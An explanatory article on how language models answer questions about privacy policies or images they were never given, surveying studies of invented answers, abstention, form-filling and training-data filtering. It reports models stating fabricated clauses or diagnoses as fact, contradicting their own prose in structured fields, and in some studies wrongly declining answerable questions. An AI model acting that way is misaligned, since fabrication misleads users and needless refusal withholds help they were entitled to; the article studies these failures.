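# How language models answer questions about privacy policies they were never shown

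## Four ways a chatbot can answer about a policy it has not been given

In a privacy policy, an organisation states what personal data it collects, what it does with them, who else receives them and how long it keeps them. In many places the law dictates much of the content. Article 13 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, requires anyone who collects personal data to give their identity, the purposes and legal basis of the processing, the recipients, any transfer abroad, the person's rights to see, correct or erase the data, and the storage period or, where that is impossible, the criteria for setting it. Policies therefore look alike. The American edition of Spotify's *Privacy Policy* (2026) has thirteen numbered sections, and anyone who has read a few other policies could guess most of the headings: data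 collected, purposes, disclosure, retention, security, children, contact details.

Few people read privacy policies in full. In a survey of 2,234 adults commissioned by eco (2026), the German internet industry association, 8% usually read policies in full, 46% read parts and 43% normally read nothing. The main reason, given by 66%, was length. In an older American survey by Pew Research Center, 9% always read the policy before agreeing to it. In *GenAIPABench*, Hamid, Samidi and colleagues calculated from word counts that the policies of five well-known services take 20 to 37 minutes to read, with Spotify's at 32. Understanding them takes longer. According to CHOICE's *How much of your personal data does Spotify collect?*, two University of Melbourne researchers needed about an hour and a half for Spotify's policy and terms of service combined.

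People often have a narrow question about a privacy policy, and typing it into a chatbot takes seconds. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, gave 22 people an assistant that could discuss the policy of whatever website they were visiting. One participant wanted to know when YouTube deletes search queries, and another asked whether there was a form for GDPR requests, both of which could be answered in a sentence.

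### Tools that could only quote

*Polisis* (Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues, 2018) describes PriBot, a program that answered such questions before today's chatbots existed and could not make some of their errors. Given a link to a policy, PriBot downloaded the page and cut it into segments of a few sentences each. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, then labelled the segments and the user's question by topic, such as retention, security or sharing with third parties. PriBot scored each segment by how well its labels matched those of the question, and displayed the best ones word for word.

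The researchers tested PriBot on 120 questions that people had asked companies on Twitter, after two of the researchers had marked the correct passages by hand. Its top result was correct for 68% of the questions, and one of its top three was correct for 82%. PriBot needed a policy because it answered by ranking the policy's passages, so even its wrong answers were real, though irrelevant, passages from the policy. If even the best passage scored poorly, the program could warn the user that the policy might not contain an answer.

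When a chatbot quotes a policy, the user still has to make sense of legal prose, as Freiberger and colleagues point out. Users may also accept passages that don't answer their question. Harkous and colleagues also asked 700 online workers to rate answers, and showed one group passages picked at random from the right policy. For 37% of the questions, a majority of raters accepted the first random passage as relevant. The researchers themselves marked a random passage as correct 8% of the time. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that raters often accept policy language because it sounds like an answer.

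### What a language model has to work with

Chatbots such as ChatGPT compose their answers using a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025), developers train such a model by having it complete sentences from a very large body of text, called the training data. Its early predictions are close to random. Training improves them by gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters. Some randomness remains in the finished product, so the same question can get different answers.

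OpenAI says that the finished model keeps no copies of its training texts. Even if so, quite specific facts could survive in the weights, and OpenAI acknowledges on the same page that answers may include personal details of people who appear many times on the public internet. Similarly, a policy that many sites copy and discuss presumably leaves more behind than one on a small site that nobody links to. *Web search*, a help page from the French AI developer Mistral, explains the "knowledge cutoff", the date when the collection of training data ended. The model has no built-in information about anything later.

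A model can also draw on its context window, the text available to it while it answers. That includes the user's question, the earlier conversation, any file the user has attached, any web page the software has fetched, and the answer so far. *Context windows*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, likens it to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic gives 200,000 tokens as the standard capacity of the models it describes there. Ten policies that Freiberger and colleagues used for a speed test ran from 1,727 to 41,249 tokens, so the longest would fit nearly five times over. When a policy is missing from the window, it is usually because nobody put it there, rather than for lack of room.

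When a model has the privacy policy, it predicts its answer from text that includes the actual clauses, and the user can check the answer against them. Without the policy, it predicts an answer in the same way, but from only the question, the company name and whatever it retained from training.

### The four routes

Suppose a user gives a chatbot only a company's name and the question "How long is my data stored?", which is one of Hamid and colleagues' test questions. The chatbot can produce an answer in four ways.

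- **Training memory.** The training data contained the policy, or articles about it, and the model reproduces the substance.
- **Retrieval.** The chatbot's software searches the web or a file store during the conversation and places what it finds in the context window.
- **Invention.** The model has no text and recalls none, and it produces a clause of the kind that such policies usually contain. Researchers also call this confabulation.
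- **Abstention.** The chatbot declines to answer, for instance by replying that it does not have the document.

The user does not always choose which of these ways the chatbot answers. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may search the web automatically when current information would help. In Mistral's assistant, the user can turn on web search from a menu. Two products can therefore handle the same question differently, and the user may not notice.

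The table shows how a chatbot might answer the question about three companies: Spotify; a two-person shop that sells guitar strings online and has a policy on its own website; and a company the user made up. The answers are illustrations, but the Spotify details match its current policy.

| Route | Spotify | The guitar-string shop | The made-up company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training memory | "Search queries go after 90 days; streaming history stays for the life of the account," if the training data covered a recent edition | Probably nothing specific to reproduce | Nothing to reproduce |
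| Retrieval | The current retention section, if the search finds the right edition | The shop's own clause, if the search finds the page | No policy, or that of a company with a similar name |
| Invention | "Spotify keeps your data while your account is active and for 30 days afterwards" | "The shop keeps your data while your account is active and for 30 days afterwards" | The same sentence again, with the made-up name |
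| Abstention | "I don't have Spotify's current policy here" | "I don't have this shop's policy" | "I can't find a company of that name" |

Even for Spotify, a reply that gives a single number is incomplete at best, however the chatbot arrived at it, because the retention period depends on the type of data. Under section 6 of its current policy, Spotify keeps personal data in search queries for 90 days and streaming history for the life of the account. It deletes data from age checks immediately, and keeps some other data after an account has closed, for legal and other reasons.

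The routes are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. A model could reproduce the sentence "Spotify deletes search queries after 90 days" from training data or base it on a page that the software had just fetched. It could also produce the sentence with no text at all, because 90 days is a believable retention period. The wording would be the same in each case and, today, true. Vaguer sentences are even more likely to be true. "We keep your personal data only as long as necessary" opens Spotify's current retention section, and it opened the one in Spotify's *Privacy Policy* (2021), an edition for South Korea that the company has since withdrawn. The guitar-string shop very likely has something similar. A model could attribute that clause to almost any company and be right most of the time, but a clause produced without any text to base it on is invented even if it is true.

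Only the made-up company removes the ambiguity. It has no policy, so any clause a chatbot attributes to it is either invented or taken from another company's policy.

Users have little evidence of whether a chatbot's answer comes from the policy. One participant in the study by Freiberger and colleagues sometimes doubted that it did, because the assistant phrased the information more like an assumption. The participant was judging by tone, but a chatbot can also state an invented clause firmly.

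Abstention, in which the chatbot says "I do not have this policy," is the only one of the four routes that the user can see. It is easily confused with an answer such as "The policy gives no retention period," which is a claim about the document that nobody can responsibly make without the text. That answer is right when the policy really leaves the question open, but a chatbot that was never given the policy is making it up.

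Even a careful system can fail to distinguish the two. Freiberger and colleagues rebuilt their assistant to answer from retrieved passages of the policy, and instructed it to decline when those passages gave too little support. It declined with the sentence "The privacy policy does not provide sufficient context to reliably answer this question." It gave this reply to 143 of the 339 questions they put to the new version. The researchers judged 45 of these refusals right, because the policy did not contain the information, and another 42 acceptable, because the policy was vague. In 13 cases the software had captured only part of the policy. In the other 43, either the question needed a reading of the whole policy or the search had missed the relevant passage. One user asked about security measures and got the standard refusal, although the policy listed firewalls, encryption and access controls.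 The assistant was right to decline based on the passages it had, but it wrongly attributed the gap to the policy.

### Three errors that look the same

A chatbot can give a wrong retention period for at least three different reasons, and a fix for one does nothing for the others. People tend to call the error a hallucination without looking for the cause.

The model may have had the right text and misread it. This was rare in Freiberger and colleagues' rebuilt assistant. Among the 196 questions it answered, they found one factual mistake caused by a wrong inference from text it had retrieved correctly. Anyone can catch such a mistake by comparing the answer with the policy.

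An outdated text causes a different problem, because the answer may accurately describe a policy the company really did publish. The retention section of Spotify's 2021 policy names no fixed period, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would not tell an American listener about the 90-day limit. (The two editions are for different countries, so the passage of time may not explain the whole difference.) A clearer case is Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, which in 2025 introduced a five-year retention period for users who let the company train models on their chats. Everyone else stayed at 30 days. A model with an earlier cutoff would answer "30 days" to all of them, which is still correct for some users but badly wrong for the rest. Retrieval lowers this risk but doesn't remove it, since Spotify's 2021 edition is still online under a notice that it is no longer valid. Hamid and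 colleagues found that chatbots often referred to outdated material from training even when they had been given the current policy.

A chatbot can also describe a policy that the model never had in any form. If it says that the guitar-string shop keeps data for 30 days, it isn't basing that claim on any text, so it hasn't misread the policy or relied on an outdated version. Someone has to supply the policy, or the chatbot has to abstain.

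Chatbots mix these kinds of answer in real conversations. In the first version of their assistant, Freiberger and colleagues supplied the policy, but the model still told a user that PayPal undergoes external audits of its anonymisation rules, a detail not in the policy. They counted five fabrications of various kinds among 368 answers, excluding answers in which the model correctly filled a gap in the policy from general knowledge. In those excluded answers, the assistant gave the user no sign that it had stopped drawing on the policy.

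## Why a model answers when the text is missing

A language model has no built-in step that checks whether a document was provided, though the software around it sometimes checks. The model declines to answer only if its training has made "I don't have the policy" a likelier continuation than a typical data-retention clause. Small changes to the request can affect which is likelier, and so can the answer format the user asks for.

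Most experiments on missing inputs use images or documents other than privacy policies. The closest match to a user forgetting to include a policy comes from finance.

### A failed upload

Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, built a benchmark called FailSafeQA from the annual reports that American listed companies file with their regulator. Most of its 220 test cases are questions about a report, and about a sixth are writing tasks, such as drafting a blog post from it. In one version of each case, the researchers left out the report but kept the wording that introduced it, which is roughly what a model receives when an upload fails. In another, they attached an unrelated report. The right response in both versions was to decline and tell the user what was wrong. A separate language model graded the responses from 1 to 6, and a 4 or better counted as a pass.

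All 24 models were better at answering than at declining. When the report was missing, pass rates ranged from 21% to 68%. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 43% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 22%. All but one model did better with an irrelevant report than with none, with pass rates from 32% to 95%. The model that scored 95% is a finance model made by Writer, the researchers' employer, and it passed 66% of the time when the report was missing. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

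A missing document is harder for a model to handle than a wrong one. A plausible reason is that only the wrong document puts text in the context window that conflicts with the question. This conflict would be weaker for privacy policies, because another company's policy looks much like the right one.

Some of the failures could have been correct answers recalled from training. The grading would not have shown this, because a model passed only by declining to answer. But one sample question, "Why did the company make more money in 2017?", names no company, so a model has nothing to recall. It can only offer general business knowledge or make something up.

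How well a model answered questions did not predict how well it declined them. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best at handling misspelled questions, incomplete questions and badly scanned reports, but it failed 41% of the cases in which it should have declined. When the report was missing or irrelevant, GPT-4o passed half of the questions but only a quarter of the writing tasks. Software can detect a failed upload before the model sees the question, as Kamble and colleagues point out, but it can't detect an irrelevant document that early.

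### Images that nobody attached

Researchers have tested newer models more with missing images than with missing documents. Applying those results to text is an inference, because a model may be able to reproduce a public policy from its training data but can't do the same with a stranger's X-ray. The image tests are therefore easier to interpret, since any specific detail in the answer is invented, as with the made-up company in the previous section.

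In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models with no image. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The models gave such answers, which the researchers call mirages, more than 60% of the time on average across the categories.

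The researchers then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations. Mirages became more frequent, with most models producing them 90% to 100% of the time, presumably because the instruction implies that there is evidence. The question "According to Spotify's privacy policy, how long is my data stored?" similarly implies that the model has been given the policy.

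Those tests used the models' APIs. The models acknowledged a missing image more often in the consumer apps, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that the companies have added safeguards there. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the message brought the rates back to levels similar to those in the API tests.

Mirages can also be right. On six established benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy when the researchers withheld the images. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept about 71%. Lucky guesses inflate this ratio somewhat. On a yes-or-no benchmark, random guessing alone would keep a large share of a model's normal accuracy. But MicroVQA questions have five options, so GPT-5.1's 44% is well above the 20% expected from guessing.

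Without the policy's text, a model has to rely on general knowledge, clues in the question's wording, or test questions that leaked into its training data. The clues can be surprisingly informative. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10% on unseen questions. A model could plausibly use similar clues to do well on questions about a privacy policy it was never shown.

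Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when they told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when they removed the image without telling it. On one benchmark that covers 30 academic subjects, the model scored higher without the warning in 23 subjects and lower in five. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has two modes of operation, one cautious and one that proceeds as if an image were there. They did not look inside the model, though, and the extra instruction may just have changed how it worked through the questions.

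### Why the reported rates differ so much

Two other studies seem to disagree with *Mirage*, in opposite directions. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) sent 11,700 requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a picture of a skin mole, but attached no image. Most requests gave the patient's age, sex and race. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the work, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time and declined the other 82%.

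*Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE), a benchmark by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested 28 models on 1,116 chemistry, biology and materials science questions whose images had been removed. Only 9.2% of the 31,248 responses acknowledged that the image was missing.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study asked for and what it counted.

| Study | What the request contained | What the researchers counted | Result |
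|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | A question about an image | Answers with no mention of a missing image and no sign of doubt | Over 60% |
| Vohra | A false note of one attachment, and a form whose diagnosis field could stay empty | Forms with a diagnosis filled in | 18% |
| Han and colleagues | An exam-style question with a demand for a final answer | Responses that cited the missing image and gave no answer | 9.2% |

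Asadi and colleagues would not count a response such as "I can't see the image, but the answer is probably B" as a mirage, and Han and colleagues would not count it as an acknowledgement. So the 90.8% of responses outside the 9.2% were not all mirages. Some were empty, some were errors, and some may have been reasonable deductions from the text of the question.

The low rate in Vohra's study needs a different explanation. The false note about an attachment came from *Mirage*, which had found that such notes raise the rate, so the wording of the request was not what kept it low. But the form had an explicit place for declining, the models were newer, and requests for a diagnosis may trigger caution that a question about a licence plate does not. Nobody has separated these influences, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

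The averages also combine models that behave very differently, so they are a poor guide to any one model. Based on the rates Vohra reports, GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in about half of the requests that described a patient. Claude did so in roughly 4% of all its requests and Gemini in hardly any. In SEE, Claude Opus 5 never acknowledged a missing image in the required way, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in 0.8% of responses, GPT-6 Astra in 48% and Grok 4.7 in 51%.

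A single word can change how often the same model answers. When Vohra asked Claude about a "skin mole" and gave no patient details, it declined every time. With "I am a 65-year-old white man" added, 94 of 100 responses named melanoma. When Vohra then changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude again declined every time. The same change affected GPT-5.4 much less, with its most common diagnosis for one patient group going from 62% of responses to 65%. A test that uses only one wording can therefore make a model look almost completely safe or unsafe, depending on the wording chosen.

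In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in the explanation that there was no image but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Someone who read only the explanations would have recorded those responses as refusals, while software that read only the diagnosis field would have received a diagnosis of melanoma.

### When the answer has to fit a form

Businesses often use models to fill in forms that other programs then read. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how this affects models' tendency to invent answers. Thirteen models received social media posts with their like and reply counts, but not the text of the replies. They were asked how people were reacting, which nobody could know from the counts.

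Usman asked for the answer in three formats: ordinary prose; a form in which the model could enter "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty; and a form with required fields, including a fixed list of moods, and no option to decline. The table gives the share of responses that contained invented reactions.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way to decline | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
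| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 went from inventing an answer in one of 40 responses to doing so in all 40 with the last form, although the posts and the question were the same. That form had no honest value to enter, so a model could only invent one or break the format. Claude Haiku broke the format every time, explaining in prose why it could not fill in the form, and Claude Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. These explanations were honest, but a program that expects a completed form may treat them as a crash. The 100% rate therefore measures how strongly GPT-5.5 keeps to a requested format and shows little about what it can recognise.

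In another of Usman's tests, the models received records of customer support calls that nobody had transcribed. In the required fields, GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer in all 20 trials. In the same form's field for a representative quotation, which accepted any text, it always wrote that no quotation was available. The three Claude models invented nothing on this task. One of them, Sonnet, had invented the reactions of crowds in 90% of trials, so a good result on one kind of missing text is weak evidence about another.

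Adding an "insufficient evidence" option stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers and almost always stopped Claude Opus, but it did little for most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download and run). In a stricter test of five open-weight models, the software allowed only words that fitted the form, including "insufficient evidence". The models still invented reactions in every trial. They used the option 12 times in about 200 trials, but only to rate how controversial a post was, never for the mood, the themes or the quotation. Telling GPT-5.5 not to infer the mood did not help with the required fields, although such instructions can reduce invention in prose.

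A company might use a model to record its suppliers' retention periods on a form that offers 30 days, 90 days or one year. If the software fails to fetch a supplier's policy, the model may well fill in one of those periods anyway. In a chat, the same model might have replied that the policy was missing. This is an extrapolation from Usman's synthetic posts and support calls, but the set-up is very similar.

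Tests in which the model answers in prose would miss the answers it invents when filling in forms. Usman wants developers to publish the rate of these inventions in their model cards (also called system cards), the reports that accompany new models. Usman says a card that covers only how well a model follows a format is "reporting the safety of the easy case".

### Does grading reward guessing?

Claude Haiku is smaller than Sonnet, from the same developer, but did better on the posts, which suggests that training matters more than size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing gives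 a higher expected score even when *p* is 1%. Developers who tune their models to do well on such benchmarks will tend to produce models that guess.

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Deducting points for wrong answers makes guessing less worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a one-point deduction, which GenAIPABench applies to incorrect answers, a guess scores better than abstaining only if it is more likely right than wrong, assuming that abstention scores zero. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising expressions of uncertainty, because a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh all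 the others.

Penalizing wrong answers would work well for birthdays, where a blind guess is nearly always wrong, but less well for privacy policies, where a stock clause such as "only as long as necessary" would usually gain points even with a stiff penalty. To discourage such guesses, a grader would have to check whether the model had a basis for the clause as well as whether the clause was true.

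Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors begin before any of this tuning, in the initial training. Their proof turns a language model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the classifier often mistakes false statements for valid ones or the reverse, the model must also generate false statements. Roughly, its error rate is at least twice the classifier's:

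error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is very small and the bound is strong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training. A small shop's retention period probably appears once or not at all. But companies choose from far fewer plausible periods, so the bound is weaker and a guess is more often right.

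SEE offers a check on the claim about grading because Han and colleagues scored refusals as wrong, as is standard for benchmarks. Without images, Gemini 4 Argon got 31.4% of the questions right and GPT-6 Astra got 19.9%, so this scoring would rank Astra far below Gemini. But Astra declined 48% of the questions because the image was missing, while Gemini almost never declined. Of the questions each model answered, Astra got about 38% right and Gemini about 32%. Part of Astra's lead may come from declining the harder questions, which is what a user would want it to do.

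Two of the models Kamble and colleagues tested were built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba, which made the base, trained one as a general assistant, and it passed 68% of the cases with a missing report. DeepSeek trained the other on the output of its R1 model, which works through problems step by step before answering, and it passed 24%. The later training evidently made a large difference, but the comparison can't show that rewards for correct answers were the cause, because the companies' methods differed in many other ways.

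The grading explanation fits GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 less well. Their developers also compete on benchmarks, yet both models nearly always responded in prose that there were no replies to describe. Grading may encourage models to guess, but a developer can evidently counteract that effect.

### Training that never includes a missing input

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, describe another, simpler cause. Ordinary training pairs each question with the right image, so the image is never missing and declining is never the correct response.

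They also show that training barely penalizes a model for ignoring its images. The gap in average training error between the best possible model that uses the image and the best possible model that ignores it equals *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*), the information that the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. If most answers are easy to predict from the question, this gap is small, and a model that ignores the image can do nearly as well in training as one that uses it. Much the same should hold for questions about standard clauses in privacy policies, where the text often adds little to what a reader could guess.

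Ahmed and colleagues tested the idea by training ten models, some of them several times, on a set of 3,000 questions. They paired each question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of a similar kind and an unrelated image, and trained the models to decline in the last three cases. The models gave mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images before the training, and for 3% to 18% afterwards. Training the models on refusals in general did not have this effect, so the examples of missing and wrong images seem to have caused the drop.

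This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished products, because the researchers changed one part of the training and observed the result. The result shows that training examples in which the text is missing can teach a model to decline. It is less certain that a lack of such examples explains the behaviour of commercial models, since their developers do not publish all their training data.

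In four runs with one model, the training also caused it to wrongly decline between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the proper image. The mirages that remained mostly involved wrong images of a similar kind, such as one chest X-ray in place of another. The closest equivalent in text is another company's privacy policy in place of the right one, which may be the hardest case because the two documents are similar.

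### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity could also indicate whether it has the evidence, even when its answer does not. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in two open-weight models that accept images. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity to distinguish answers that seemed to ignore the image from answers that seemed to use it.

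An observer can't tell directly whether a model has used an image, so the researchers inferred it. If the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, they labelled the answer a mirage. If it pointed out that the image was missing, they labelled the answer it gave with the image genuine. They then paired slightly reworded versions of the same question whose answers had received opposite labels, so that the probes could not rely on the topic.

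Across all the benchmarks combined, the basic probes were right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for the other, where chance is about 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers was right 65% and 52% of the time. So the internal activity contained some information that the wording did not, but the probes' lead was modest. Probes that compared the activity with and without the image were right 92% and 77% of the time, but those figures are less impressive than they look because the labels came from comparing the answers with and without the image.

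Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model relies on the question alone, and in the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They did not test this hypothesis by altering the model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed. Only the first kind has an obvious counterpart for a missing policy, although a model might conceivably build a false document in a similar way.

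Whether the model recognises a name may be a more relevant signal for privacy policies. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining appears to be the default response to a factual question, and internal features that respond to familiar names suppress it. Artificially changing such features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, can make it invent facts about unfamiliar names or refuse questions about familiar ones, which is causal evidence that the probes don't provide.

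But a model can recognize a company's name without remembering its privacy policy. Any recent model would presumably recognize "Spotify", whether or not it remembered anything from the policy's section on data retention. It probably wouldn't recognize the guitar-string shop, so it would be more likely to follow its default and decline to answer. If the same mechanism governs questions about policies, which is untested, the riskiest companies to ask about are the famous ones whose policies few websites quote.

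## Answering from what was learned in training

If a model recalls a privacy policy from its training data, the text most likely came from the web. Developers discard much of the web text they collect before training. Commercial developers publish little about how they choose what to keep, but the makers of open datasets explain their methods, which are similar to one another. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes seven of the largest open datasets. The makers of each extracted text from archived web pages, removed junk using simple rules, removed duplicates and used machine learning to pick the better pages.

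### How a policy gets into the training data

The archived pages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has released large snapshots of the web since 2008. These snapshots include privacy policies. *Privacy at Scale* (2020) built a collection of them by searching for likely policies in the address list of the May 2019 snapshot, which covers 2.65 billion pages. Common Crawl chooses which sites to revisit partly by how central they are in the web's network of links, so Spotify's pages are more likely to be included than the guitar-string shop's, even before any filtering.

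A crawler can't reach every policy. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) uses a method that starts from a company's homepage and follows links containing the word "privacy". Earlier work found that this method retrieves the policies of roughly 90% of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of American listed companies. Most of the others had no policy page, had only a PDF, or had sites that timed out or blocked the crawler. That crawler was looking for policies, and at sizeable companies, so a general crawl probably misses a larger share of small shops' policies.

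The best-known filtering rules come from C4, a dataset that Google researchers made from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), one rule deletes every line that contains "privacy policy", "terms of use", "cookie policy", "uses cookies", "use of cookies" or "use cookies". The paper that introduced C4, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), doesn't list this rule among its cleaning steps, but the same phrases appear in C4-style cleaning code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

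The rule is meant to remove notices and cookie banners from ordinary pages. It deletes individual lines, so it would remove only part of a privacy policy. The table uses an imagined policy for the guitar-string shop to show the combined effect of this rule and C4's rule that every line must end in a full stop or similar mark.

| Line in the policy | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your data and you" | Deleted | No final punctuation |
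| "This privacy policy explains how Twang Strings uses your data." | Deleted | Contains "privacy policy" |
| "We use cookies to remember your basket." | Deleted | Contains "use cookies" |
| "We delete order records after 24 months." | Kept | Breaks neither rule |
| "Order records: 24 months" | Deleted | No final punctuation |

The retention sentence stays in, but the line that names the shop is removed. A model trained on the remaining text could learn how retention clauses are usually worded without learning which shop this one came from. One mention of the privacy policy can also remove a whole paragraph, because a "line" of extracted text may be that long.

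Later datasets apply these rules differently. FineWeb kept the phrase rule, which removes less than 0.5% of the text, but dropped the punctuation rule, which on its own would have removed around 30% (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). The last line in the table would therefore survive in FineWeb. *GlotCC* (2024), a dataset for minority languages, flags text containing these phrases rather than removing it. NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data still offers a filter adapted from C4's, in *nemo_curator.stages.text.modifiers.string.c4*.

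Machine-learning filters probably reduce a model's knowledge of privacy policies more than the phrase rule does. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web dataset of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. Legal notices, a category that combines privacy policies with terms of service, disclaimers and licences, made up 0.6% of it, or about 1.2 billion tokens. They then applied two popular quality filters. One, which favours educational pages, cut the share of legal notices to 0.2%. The other, which favours text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of chatbot conversations, cut it to 0.1%. Commercial developers may filter differently, but a privacy policy is unlikely to score well on any test of how much a reader would learn from it.

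Removing duplicates from training data tends to favour commentary on a policy over the policy itself. C4 keeps only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once, so a stock passage that a thousand companies copied word for word would remain on only one page, while fifty differently worded news articles about a policy would all remain.

### What the model keeps

A single appearance of a clause in the training data usually changes a model's weights very little, but repeated appearances push the weights in the same direction and strengthen the association between a company's name and a detail such as "90 days."

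*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) gives one account of how a model's weights hold so many associations. A model has fewer internal dimensions than facts to store, so the facts overlap and interfere. The model can recall a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than this interference. The signal grows with the number of times the fact appeared in training, and the interference shrinks as the model gets bigger. The researchers use this account to motivate their statistics and do not claim to have proved it.

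What survives of a privacy policy can take three forms:

- **The wording.** The model can reproduce a passage word for word. Earlier studies that Smith and colleagues cite found more of this in larger models and for passages that occur more often in the training data.
- **The gist.** The model can state that Spotify deletes search queries after 90 days but not quote the clause. Qualifications are easy to lose this way, and in a policy they matter.
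- **Commentary.** The model has learned what journalists, lawyers or forum users wrote about the policy. It might know that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in a case that concerned the company's privacy disclosures, without having retained a line of the policy.

Commentary on a privacy policy can be accurate and still leave large gaps. Journalists write about the clause that caused a controversy, but few write about how long a company keeps delivery addresses. A model that has learned only from the coverage may answer questions about the controversial clause well but have no information about how long addresses are kept. Users can't easily tell whether an answer comes from memory of the policy's exact wording or only its gist, since a model can put quotation marks around a paraphrase.

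### Why well-known texts are easier to recall

Smith and colleagues measured the effect of frequency by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether the references were real, and a language model judged whether they were relevant. As a stand-in for how often a topic appears in training data, which the developers keep secret, the researchers counted the scholarly works on it. Across 16 open-weight models, this formula explained 60% of the variation in quality:

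quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

*P* is the number of parameters in the model, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a function that maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β. If a model scores 0.50 on one topic, its predicted score on a topic with ten times as many works is about 0.61. A model ten times as large has a predicted score of about 0.81 on the original topic. A tenfold increase in model size therefore has the larger effect, but the topics differed in frequency by a factor of nearly 40,000, so frequency can still change the score substantially.

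The smallest models mostly filled in templates. Of the nine political science references that Llama 3.2 1B gave, eight were the same book with different years. Mid-sized models often recalled a real paper but got a detail wrong. With a privacy policy, the same kind of error would be recalling the right clause but giving the wrong number of days.

For large models the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues present this as a sign that scale does not solve the problem of rare knowledge. But those topics are the two extremes, and across all 24 topics the correlation between frequency and quality for this model was only 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. Listing ten relevant works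 is also harder when only 32 exist, even with perfect recall of what was read.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer a better test of the strongest models because they separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't produce. To check whether a model had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appears and had it supply the missing item, either by continuing the sentence or by answering a question. To check recall, they asked four questions without the article, two of them in reverse, and the model had to answer each one correctly in more than half of its attempts.

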